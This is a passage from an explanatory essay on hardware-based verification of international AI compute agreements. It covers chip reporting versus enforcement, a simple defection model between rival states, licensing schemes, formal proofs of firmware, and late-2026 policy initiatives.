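The strictest and loosest proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000, even though all the proposals come from people who want an agreement. States with conflicting interests would probably disagree even more, and no proof can settle which limit is right.

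Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which chips only report from those in which chips enforce the rules. An advantage of enforcement is that no state can leave overnight, because none can change the rules alone. But if a state secretly finds a flaw that lets its own chips bypass the rules, and every update needs its signature, it can block all changes while the other states remain bound. Aarne and Petrie consider reporting more stable, because the other states can stop complying as soon as they detect a breach.

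They also made a simple model of two rivals. Each values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and a state that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. They find that even a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement. Much depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the present balance is worth 1, losing the race 0 and catastrophe −1, then breaking the agreement is worth

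0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.91

which is slightly less than keeping it. If a state considers catastrophe no worse than losing, the value rises to 1.01, and cheating pays.

Whoever controls updates or licenses could misuse them, for example to cripple a rival's economy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everyone else. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a license from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them agreed.

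Baker and colleagues offer a milder alternative, in which the inspected state's own chips issue its licenses and the other side can see every license but cannot withhold any. This seems more acceptable to a state that expects to be outvoted. It also suggests a useful theorem to prove, that the issuing chip never releases a license without recording it.

### Would cheap proofs make an agreement credible?

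If proofs take little work to produce, either government can recheck the other's firmware after every update without a full new audit. Aarne and Petrie consider firmware and the processor's logical design especially suitable for checking after the fact, while physical defenses may need a new joint design.

However, they also mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers in which some people suspect the National Security Agency planted a weakness. The suspected weakness was in the published standard, so a program proved to follow the standard would have contained it too.

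Time is a bigger problem. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is roughly right, an agreement made in time would have to work with existing chips, and proofs can't speed up the manufacture of new ones. They could help more with equipment that engineers can add to existing data centers, such as bandwidth limiters and network taps, and with the software of a neutral data center. A state that can rerun the proofs has less reason to fear that a rival's monitoring device is a spying device. The proofs could make the monitoring of declared data centers credible, but not the whole agreement, because they would not reveal a hidden site.

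As reported, none of the following initiatives from late 2026 calls for verification in hardware. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This proposal comes closest to hardware verification, since negotiators could later decide that the independent checks include chip inspections. China plans faster AI legislation and safety standards, as ifeng reported in *China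 fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.
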